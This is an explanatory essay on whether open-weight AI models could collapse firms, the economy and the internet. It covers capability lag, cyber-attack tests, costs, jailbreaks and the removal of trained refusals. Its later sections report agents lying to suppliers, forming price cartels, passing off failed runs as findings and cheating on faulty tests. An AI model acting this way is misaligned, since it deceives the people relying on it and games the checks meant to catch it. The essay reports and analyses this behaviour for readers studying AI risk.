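# Could open-source AI collapse companies, the economy and the internet? The arguments and the evidence

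## What the collapse claim says and the premises it needs

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained model, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Most of what people call "open-source AI" is open-weight. Meta made the practice popular in 2023, Chinese companies took it further, and by 2026 the best open-weight models had come close enough to the leading commercial systems to start a public dispute. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban such models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

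The most alarming view in that debate is that powerful AI anyone can download will take over the work of companies and governments. On this view, selfish people would use it to enrich themselves, and destructive people would use it to attack whatever they like. Within a few years, the internet would stop working and capitalism would collapse too.

This claim is a composite. Different writers hold different parts of it, and those who come nearest stop well short of the whole.

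In May, Daniel Miessler (2026) asked in *Could Suddenly-Great Open Source AI Crash the US Economy?* whether open models that suddenly match the best American ones could wreck an economy that has bet on about five companies. He said his worry might be wrong, and that the same event would be good news for builders and for companies in general.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in July that one probable outcome of a world dominated by open-weight models is "full AI communism", in which the state rather than the market supplies AI. The newsletter writer Zvi reprints the post in *On Kimi K3*. In it, Ball also judged that models as strong as K3 make the world only a little more dangerous, though he expects people to notice the danger from later models.

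In *a year to fix security*, the technology blogger jyn argued in September that an open-weight model will probably match the strongest closed model of the day within about a year, and that the risk of successful attacks on infrastructure will then be high. The essay mentions brownouts and calls for urgency without panic.

None of the three predicts total collapse. In August, Miessler published a second warning, *How Easy It Would Be to Hack You* (2026), in which he expected unrestricted open models to let anyone carry out frontier-level attacks within 3 to 12 months. He did not connect this warning to his economic one, although both are parts of the collapse claim.

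### Weights, inference and agents

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training until the model can predict and generate text, and that they contain much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and the hardware to run it can use the model.

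The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers. Customers send requests to those servers and get answers back, so the developer can monitor traffic, block requests or ban accounts. Those controls and the refusals that developers train into the model are its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is more like a helper you take home and use as you please. A user can retrain the model or edit its weights directly until it stops refusing.

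The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from fully closed models, which outsiders cannot access, to fully open ones, which are released with their training data and code and without limits on use. The first four levels usually count as closed, even when customers can train the model further through the developer's service.

Open source in the strict sense is at the far end of that range. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires all the necessary code, data and parameters, under legal terms that the organisation has approved. K3 does not qualify. Its licence requires businesses that rent out models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use (Willison, 2026). Moonshot calls the model "open weight", while CBS News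 uses a looser definition and lists Kimi as both open weight and open source. The distinction matters little to the collapse claim, because an attacker or a competitor can run the model from its weights without the training data. It matters more to a bank or a ministry that wants to know what is inside the model it has installed.

Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and somebody has to pay for it even when the weights are free. Open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put it in July. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* notes that a business that sells a thousand times as much AI output will pay roughly a thousand times as much to produce it. The cost varies a good deal. For GLM 5.3-flash, a fairly compact open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, jyn puts the hardware needed to run it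 at home at $5,000 to $15,000. K3 is much harder to run at home, and most of the seven providers that Willison found renting it out in late July charged $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Unlimited AI labour for everyone would therefore also require chips and electricity for everyone, which free weights do not supply.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human input. A chatbot can explain how to build a website, while an agent writes the files, runs them, reads the error messages and tries again. In one July test that Zvi records, a user told a group of K3 agents to recreate Apple's Mac operating system in a web browser. After more than three hours, they had built a copy of the interface with apps that ran, but not an operating system. The collapse claim is mostly about agents because running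 a company or breaking into a power grid requires carrying out tasks, not just giving advice.

### The six premises

Taken apart, the claim needs all of the following to be true.

1. Models near the frontier, meaning close to the most capable in existence, are available to anyone, and nobody can recall them.
2. These models can take over the work and the decisions of companies and governments.
3. Enough people will use them selfishly or destructively to do serious harm.
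4. Defence cannot keep up, so the infrastructure of the internet fails.
5. The economic structures of capitalism fail, through a financial crash or through the end of profit and wages.
6. All this happens faster than institutions can adapt.

One half of premise 1, that a released model can't be fully recalled, is close to settled. Hosting sites can delete their copies, as Bengio and colleagues note, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. The other half depends on how far those models are behind the frontier, a gap that is measured in months and changes with every release.

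Premise 2 requires much more than AI that helps people work. A model might draft every contract in a law firm while the partners still choose the clients and answer for the mistakes. For the collapse claim to hold, AI would have to choose the clients as well.

Premise 3 doesn't specify how many users are "enough". A few hundred malicious users might be enough if an agent lets each of them attack thousands of targets automatically, but it would take far more if each attack still required skill and patience. Selfish users each do little damage, but the damage adds up. One company that floods a public office with automated claims is a nuisance, but a hundred thousand such companies could stop the office working.

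Premise 4 includes an easily missed step, from attackers gaining on defenders to the internet collapsing. Attackers may gain, as jyn believes they are doing now, while the internet keeps working, just as people can go on living in a city where burglary rises for years.

Premise 5 covers two very different failures. In a crash, investors find out that AI companies will earn much less than their share prices implied, and the losses spread to lenders, pension funds and employers. Markets have recovered from crashes before. The end of profit and wages would be more severe. If AI could supply almost any service for the price of the electricity, firms could charge little more than that and most people would have no paid work. Ball's state-supplied AI would be a smaller change than either, since a public service would replace one market and nothing would have to stop working.

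Premise 6 is that open-source AI will bring change faster than regulators, insurers and engineers can respond. The change would have to be at least as large as the technical changes that banks, courts and utilities have absorbed over decades.

If each of the six premises has a 70 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. But they are not independent. An AI able to run a company is probably also good at breaking into one, so if either premise 2 or premise 4 is true, the other is more likely to be true as well. That can raise the joint probability, but never above the probability of the weakest premise, here 70 percent. Anyone who is nearly certain of the full claim therefore has to be nearly certain of every premise.

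Even if the full claim is false, parts of it could still be true. An attack on infrastructure requires premises 1, 3 and 4, and would do damage even if AI never ran a firm. A crash in AI shares doesn't require malicious users. Closed models could put people out of work just as open ones could.

Some of the premises also make others harder to meet. The largest models run in data centres, so a long failure of power and networks would switch off much of the AI that had supposedly replaced the workforce. Ball predicts that free models will reduce the leading labs' profits, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* accepts this. If that happens, less investment goes into the next generation of models, which makes premises 2 and 6 harder to meet.

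### Disruption, crisis and collapse

People use "collapse" for anything from a bad week on the stock market to the end of organised society. It helps to distinguish three levels. A disruption is a local loss that is soon repaired. A crisis is severe and widespread, but recoverable. A collapse is the loss of a core function across a whole society, such as power, payments or communications, with no recovery for months or years. The level depends more on the society's ability to absorb a shock, adapt and recover, which Bengio and colleagues call resilience, than on how frightening the event is.

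A one-day cloud outage is a disruption, though it may feel like a collapse. A cloud provider rents out computing over the internet, and when a big one fails, shops cannot take orders and apps stop working in many countries at once. The loss is limited to services that depend on that provider. Other networks keep running, engineers find the fault, and most customers are back online by the next day.

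The financial crisis of 2008 is harder to classify. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed for good, credit dried up across the world, and many people who lost their jobs waited years for another. But cards and cash machines kept working, governments and central banks propped up the remaining banks, and output eventually recovered. Individual firms collapsed, but the functions they served survived. By the same reasoning, the bankruptcy of a leading AI lab would not be a collapse, even if it ruined many investors.

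A country that lost both electronic payments and electricity for months would be an example of collapse. Each loss would make the other harder to repair, because payment systems run on electricity, and repair crews and fuel suppliers expect to be paid. People could improvise with cash, generators and rationing, which would save lives but wouldn't restore normal payments or power, so it would still be a collapse. If the government had most of the grid and the banks running again within two weeks, the same event would be a crisis instead.

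| Level | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Outages, thefts or business failures that investigators trace to AI, with repair in days or weeks | Losses and outages that stay flat while capable models spread |
| Crisis | Heavy losses in many sectors or countries at once; emergency action by governments or central banks | Losses that stay within a few firms and that insurers, lenders and customers absorb |
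| Collapse | A core function down across a country, backups failing too, and repeated repairs that do not hold | Prompt restoration after the worst attacks; working manual fallbacks; defenders who use the same models to find and fix flaws first |

The table doesn't include high scores on hacking benchmarks because they help show whether attackers have the means to attack, but not whether anything would stay broken. A collapse of this kind would be new, so the useful early evidence is whether repairs take longer from one incident to the next and whether one failure starts to delay recovery from another.

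By this measure, the crash that Miessler fears is a crisis, and the brownouts that jyn mentions are disruptions unless they spread and last. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects "increased volatility", with people who have AI assistants doing both wonderful and horrible things, which also falls short of collapse. Before K3's weights came out, Zvi put the chance of regretting the release at about 10 percent and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2 percent, and he almost ruled out widespread social chaos. He limited that judgement to K3, and thought that releasing the weights of something like Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, would be a different matter. Interconnects disagrees, arguing that even an open Mythos would have done relatively minor harm in July, but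 concedes that this will not stay true of stronger models.

The most direct argument against collapse comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but eager to react to them. He expects criminals with open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, causing a panic that makes the state step in long before the internet goes down. This argument could fail if a danger came without a smaller incident first to serve as a warning. His best example is biological attacks, which are so rare that AI might go from doubling their effect to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone tries one. Hacking happens every day, so it should give plenty of warning.

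The argument still has a gap, because the reaction Alexander has in mind is a ban on open-weight AI, and a ban cannot remove copies that people already hold. jyn expects any banned model to reappear on file-sharing sites. A late ban would slow the next model but leave the current one in circulation. To prevent a collapse in time, the state would also have to take slower, more routine measures, such as making utilities install fixes, paying for fixes at hospitals that cannot afford them, and disconnecting vulnerable systems from the network.

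## How capable and how widely available open-weight models are

A late ban would leave the models already released in circulation, so its effect depends on how capable those models are. People usually describe this as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and ten months, and they differ mainly because they measure different things.

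### Measuring the lag

The lag is an open-weight model's release date minus the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then a day old, and got 3.4 months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached the same score in March. The formula does not account for how much the best closed model has improved since then. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

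Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did the same subtraction with a different index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day and drops when a stronger open-weight model appears, so "about three months" describes the lag only on that date. Raschka also lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

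Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been behind by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by roughly 8 points, so the gap in ability may be wider than "four months" suggests. The scores are also too uncertain for a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag to mean much. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of about 152, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5.

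The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can deliberately train a model to do well on a public test, or accidentally include its questions in the training data, and the score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

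Z.ai, for example, placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model privately on rewriting command-line tools in another programming language. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42 percent, against 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 80 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. It also scored well below the older Opus 4.6. On one public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 percent and Opus 4.8 got 97.1 percent, but all strong models score too close to the maximum on that test for it to show a gap. Taking all its tests together, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months. Another index had put the model's lag at 3.4 months.

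The lag also varies by subject. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Zvi's own median guess for Kimi K3's overall lag was six months, because he thought benchmarks overstated its ability.

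It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's general index put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of task that open and closed models can finish. It put the gap at 4.4 months and calculated that open models' ability was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open models would soon be ahead. Mozilla campaigns for open models, however, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The longer record doesn't suggest that open models are about to overtake closed ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout, and treats its stability as an achievement for labs with much smaller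 budgets.

### Tests of hacking ability

Hacking ability is particularly relevant to the claim that open-source AI could cause a collapse. The most detailed public comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and looked for the closed models that each one equalled.

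The first part consisted of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each tested one skill, such as taking apart a compiled program or exploiting a flaw in a website. A technical person with little security experience could do the easiest 18 tasks, while the hardest 8 required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

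The second part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Each step depended on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and began with access to the network. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber tasks.

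AISI's overall result, a lag of four to seven months, therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models. Its lag was four months on the narrow tasks and seven on the long attack. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It regards the long attack as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks for that test, and because a stall could mean either that the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or that it has lost track of a long plan.

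The open-weight models were much cheaper. One 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared the cost of pairs of models on tasks both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real bills could differ. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, which is a serious advantage on tasks V4-Pro can do but doesn't help much on a network where it keeps getting stuck at the same place.

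The simulated network had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A competent security team might have stopped a run that got halfway through it. The results are good evidence of how the models rank against each other, but they don't reliably indicate how often the models would succeed against a real target such as a bank. They may also slightly understate what the open models can do, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

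AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together later that month, just before Moonshot published its weights. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. Anthropic had announced one of the four, Mythos Preview, in April, so an open-weight model completed the attack about three months later, but much less reliably.

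K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading closed models achieved the best outcome for an attacker, running commands of their choice on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was clearly more dependable over long attacks than GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on the hardest set of problems.

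At the current pace, a lead of a few months makes a large difference in capability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, times as long, and a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, which probably made the difference larger. If open-weight models stay the same number of months behind, the length of task they can handle also doubles two or three times a year, which is bad news for defenders.

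### Free to download, expensive to run

Anyone with enough disk space can download K3, but few people can run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the file is about 1.56 terabytes. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run it, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more. K3's announcement added to a sell-off in technology shares in July. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone quoted an analyst, Max Weinbach, who was skeptical that the model was cheap. Running it well takes racks of Nvidia hardware that cost $4 million to $6 million each.

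Smaller models need much less hardware. The blogger jyn's figure of $5,000 to $15,000 for a home machine was for a compact Z.ai model. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as K3, runs on a single high-end graphics chip or a well-equipped Mac. According to *Claude Fable FOMO?* in the Financial Express, it ties with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on a common coding test.

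The smaller machine runs a weaker model, though. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. The best open model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader on the same index, so limiting oneself to a single chip sacrifices far more ability than limiting oneself to open weights. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year.

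Most users of the largest models rent them instead, from companies that already have the chips. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* that nobody is running these models on their own devices. Suppose a firm could buy a rack to run K3 for $5 million and use it for four years. A typical task on K3 cost $0.94 in July, according to an estimate from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that appears in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The price of the rack would pay for about 5.3 million rented tasks, or roughly 3,600 a day for four years. Renting is cheaper for a firm with less work than that, even before counting the electricity, cooling and engineers that a rack needs.

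Renting a large open-weight model may not save much money either, because a low price per token helps less when the model uses more tokens to finish a task. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. Yet K3 cost $0.94 per task, only about 10 percent less than Sol's $1.04.

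If most people have to rent, the companies they rent from can to some extent replace the developer as gatekeeper. A company that runs K3 for its customers can monitor their requests and close their accounts. But customers can also rent only the chips and load the weights themselves. CAISI did something similar for its tests when it downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. A criminal with money and some technical skill could do this without Z.ai's permission.

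### Why a release is permanent and safeguards do not last

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone switch.

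Popular models are downloaded far more often. According to *Technically*, Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone. Downloads are not the same as users, but a recall would have to reach every surviving copy. Legal terms are a weak substitute for a recall. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

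Safeguards fail for a related reason. Monitoring, filters and account bans are part of the developer's service, not the file that people download, and anyone who has the weights can undo the trained refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models deliberately altered to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

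A malicious user might not have to alter GLM-5.2 to misuse it. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the model a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

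CAISI's results are more mixed: GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, but none of 10 tasks that asked it to work as an agent and build an exploit. CAISI suggests that the model's refusals depend on whether a request sounds malicious. If so, it would help a criminal who leaves out the motive as well as a legitimate security tester.

In the government tests, the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. GLM-5.2 is months behind the best closed models for an honest user, but it may be the strongest model available to a criminal whom those models keep refusing.

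Closed models can be tricked as well. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for everyone once they know about the problem, as The Next Web notes, while a developer of open-weight models can fix only the next release.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that keep working when a hostile user controls the model. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to unlock later. Casper and colleagues report some success with biology, where filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous topics. One such filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team's filter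 did not work on gpt-oss.

Hacking is a harder case, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack a system as to defend one. A second approach trains the model to resist later changes, but someone can undo any safeguard with enough retraining, so this approach can at best make the job slow and expensive. Developers currently have no dependable way to release a model that is good at finding software flaws and also prevent people from using it to attack.

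### Who actually has near-frontier AI

Premise 1 is that models close to the most capable in existence are available to anyone and that nobody can recall them. It is true that nobody can recall them, but whether such models are available depends on the user and on what counts as close.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were between three and seven months behind the closed models that companies sell, and further behind on some private tests. That gap is small by most standards, but the premise refers to the most capable models in existence. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the real lag is longer, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

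The whole premise is roughly true for a government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group. They can buy or rent the hardware, hire people to run it, and use the model without any outside company seeing what they do with it.

An individual with some technical skill and a few hundred dollars can use the same models, but not at the same scale. At AISI's prices, $500 pays for about ten runs of GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. Running it once against each of 10,000 such networks would cost $460,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford but most teenagers could not. The same number of runs with V4-Pro would cost about $12,000, but with a much smaller chance of success.

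People who can only run AI on a home computer have the least access to near-frontier models. If Epoch AI's 2025 finding still holds, the models they can run are up to a year behind the frontier, though the lag may be longer for hacking because the finding is about general ability. With a lag of only a year, home computers could at some point in 2027 run models as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public in April 2026.

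## Whether AI could take over the work of companies and governments

Premise 2 requires models that can run companies and ministries, and a model that can break into a company's network may not be able to run the company. Whether AI could take over this work depends on what "take over" means, because people use the phrase for three different things. AI might do an organisation's tasks while people make the decisions. It might have the authority to make decisions without asking anyone, such as awarding a contract or dismissing a worker. Or it might hold power that people cannot take back.

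### From doing the tasks to holding the power

A city's procurement office, which buys things like road salt and school meals, might at first use an AI agent to draft calls for tender, check that each bid is complete and rank the bids. An officer reads the ranking and chooses. The agent does most of the work, but the officer can overrule it or go back to doing the job without it.

The agent is much faster than the officer, so its rankings pile up waiting for a signature. The city lets it award contracts under $50,000 by itself, and raises the limit to $500,000 when the savings look good. The agent now has the authority to decide, though the council can withdraw that authority with one vote.

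Some years later, the officers who knew how to judge a bid have retired, and the city has not replaced them. Suppliers have built their own software around the agent's. The council still has the legal right to switch the agent off, but schools would go without meals while the city hired and trained new staff, so no council does. The agent has reached this position without seeking power or resisting anybody. If a vendor can change how the agent ranks bids, the vendor holds the power rather than the agent.

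A practical test for the last step is whether the office could work for a month without the agent. An office could rehearse for this, much as hospitals rehearse for power cuts.

### How much of the work AI can do

Some of the best evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The AI succeeds at a project only if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

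When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Another increase by the same factor would bring the success rate to about 100 percent. Progress may slow because the remaining projects are probably harder for AI, but the present failure rate can't be relied on to last.

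For now, the AI isn't clearly cheaper. The evaluators gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project. If it used the whole budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, and somebody would still have to pick out the one in six that was good enough.

Another AI cannot yet do that checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed only 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model itself was crude and untextured.

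Even a perfect score would not settle whether premise 2 is true. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this kind of test are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do all the work of a profession. A freelance project comes with a brief and a set of files, so someone at the client's company has already decided what to commission and why.

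Epoch AI tested models on ordinary office work by giving them its own employees' tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marking the results as it would mark an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch would still have sent every piece of work back for revision.

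In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but a manager relying on the conclusion would have no reason to doubt it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including newer ones from both companies, and none met the standard for employees. But Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. People will probably continue to delegate work to AI one task at a time, while their job titles stay the same.

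An organisation also needs routine work to be right every time, but most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do once. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of reliability, with 544 elementary questions that a model should get right on every attempt. One of them asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Google reports that the leading models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months, but it has asked the public to send in everyday questions the models still get wrong. Small error rates matter because office work has many steps. If an agent is right 99 percent of the time on each of 20 steps, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole job right only about 82 percent of the time.

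### Agents in charge of a business

Running a business means making decisions as well as doing tasks. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, let Claude run a vending machine at Anthropic's headquarters in a trial called Project Vend. Claude lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and was talked into steep discounts by employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In December 2025, a trial at the Wall Street Journal added a second agent as chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

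Models have since become much better at this, at least in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515. The open-weight GLM-5.2 ended with $8,314, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. Being good at office tasks doesn't guarantee success here. Fable 5.1, which tied for first in Epoch AI's test, made only $5,422.

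Some models made money in ways that would worry a business owner. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. When several agents ran vending machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, so this behaviour can change from one version to the next.

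Running a real shop has been harder. In spring 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card and a San Francisco shop with two human employees. By September, $60,000 was left and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how a reporter from the local news site SFGate found no other customers and little worth buying. Part of the difficulty is the location, where the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and plenty of human managers might have lost money too.

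It is unclear whether Luna is really in charge, because people in the store keep much of the authority. Luna deals with suppliers and tracks deliveries, and in August it fired an employee for lateness and for charging snacks to the store. But the SFGate reporter wrote that people still have to approve its decisions. One clerk told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, and it has repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster. He also called it a decent manager.

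A company run entirely by AI would need many agents, which would read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how this affects their behaviour in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to cheat. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

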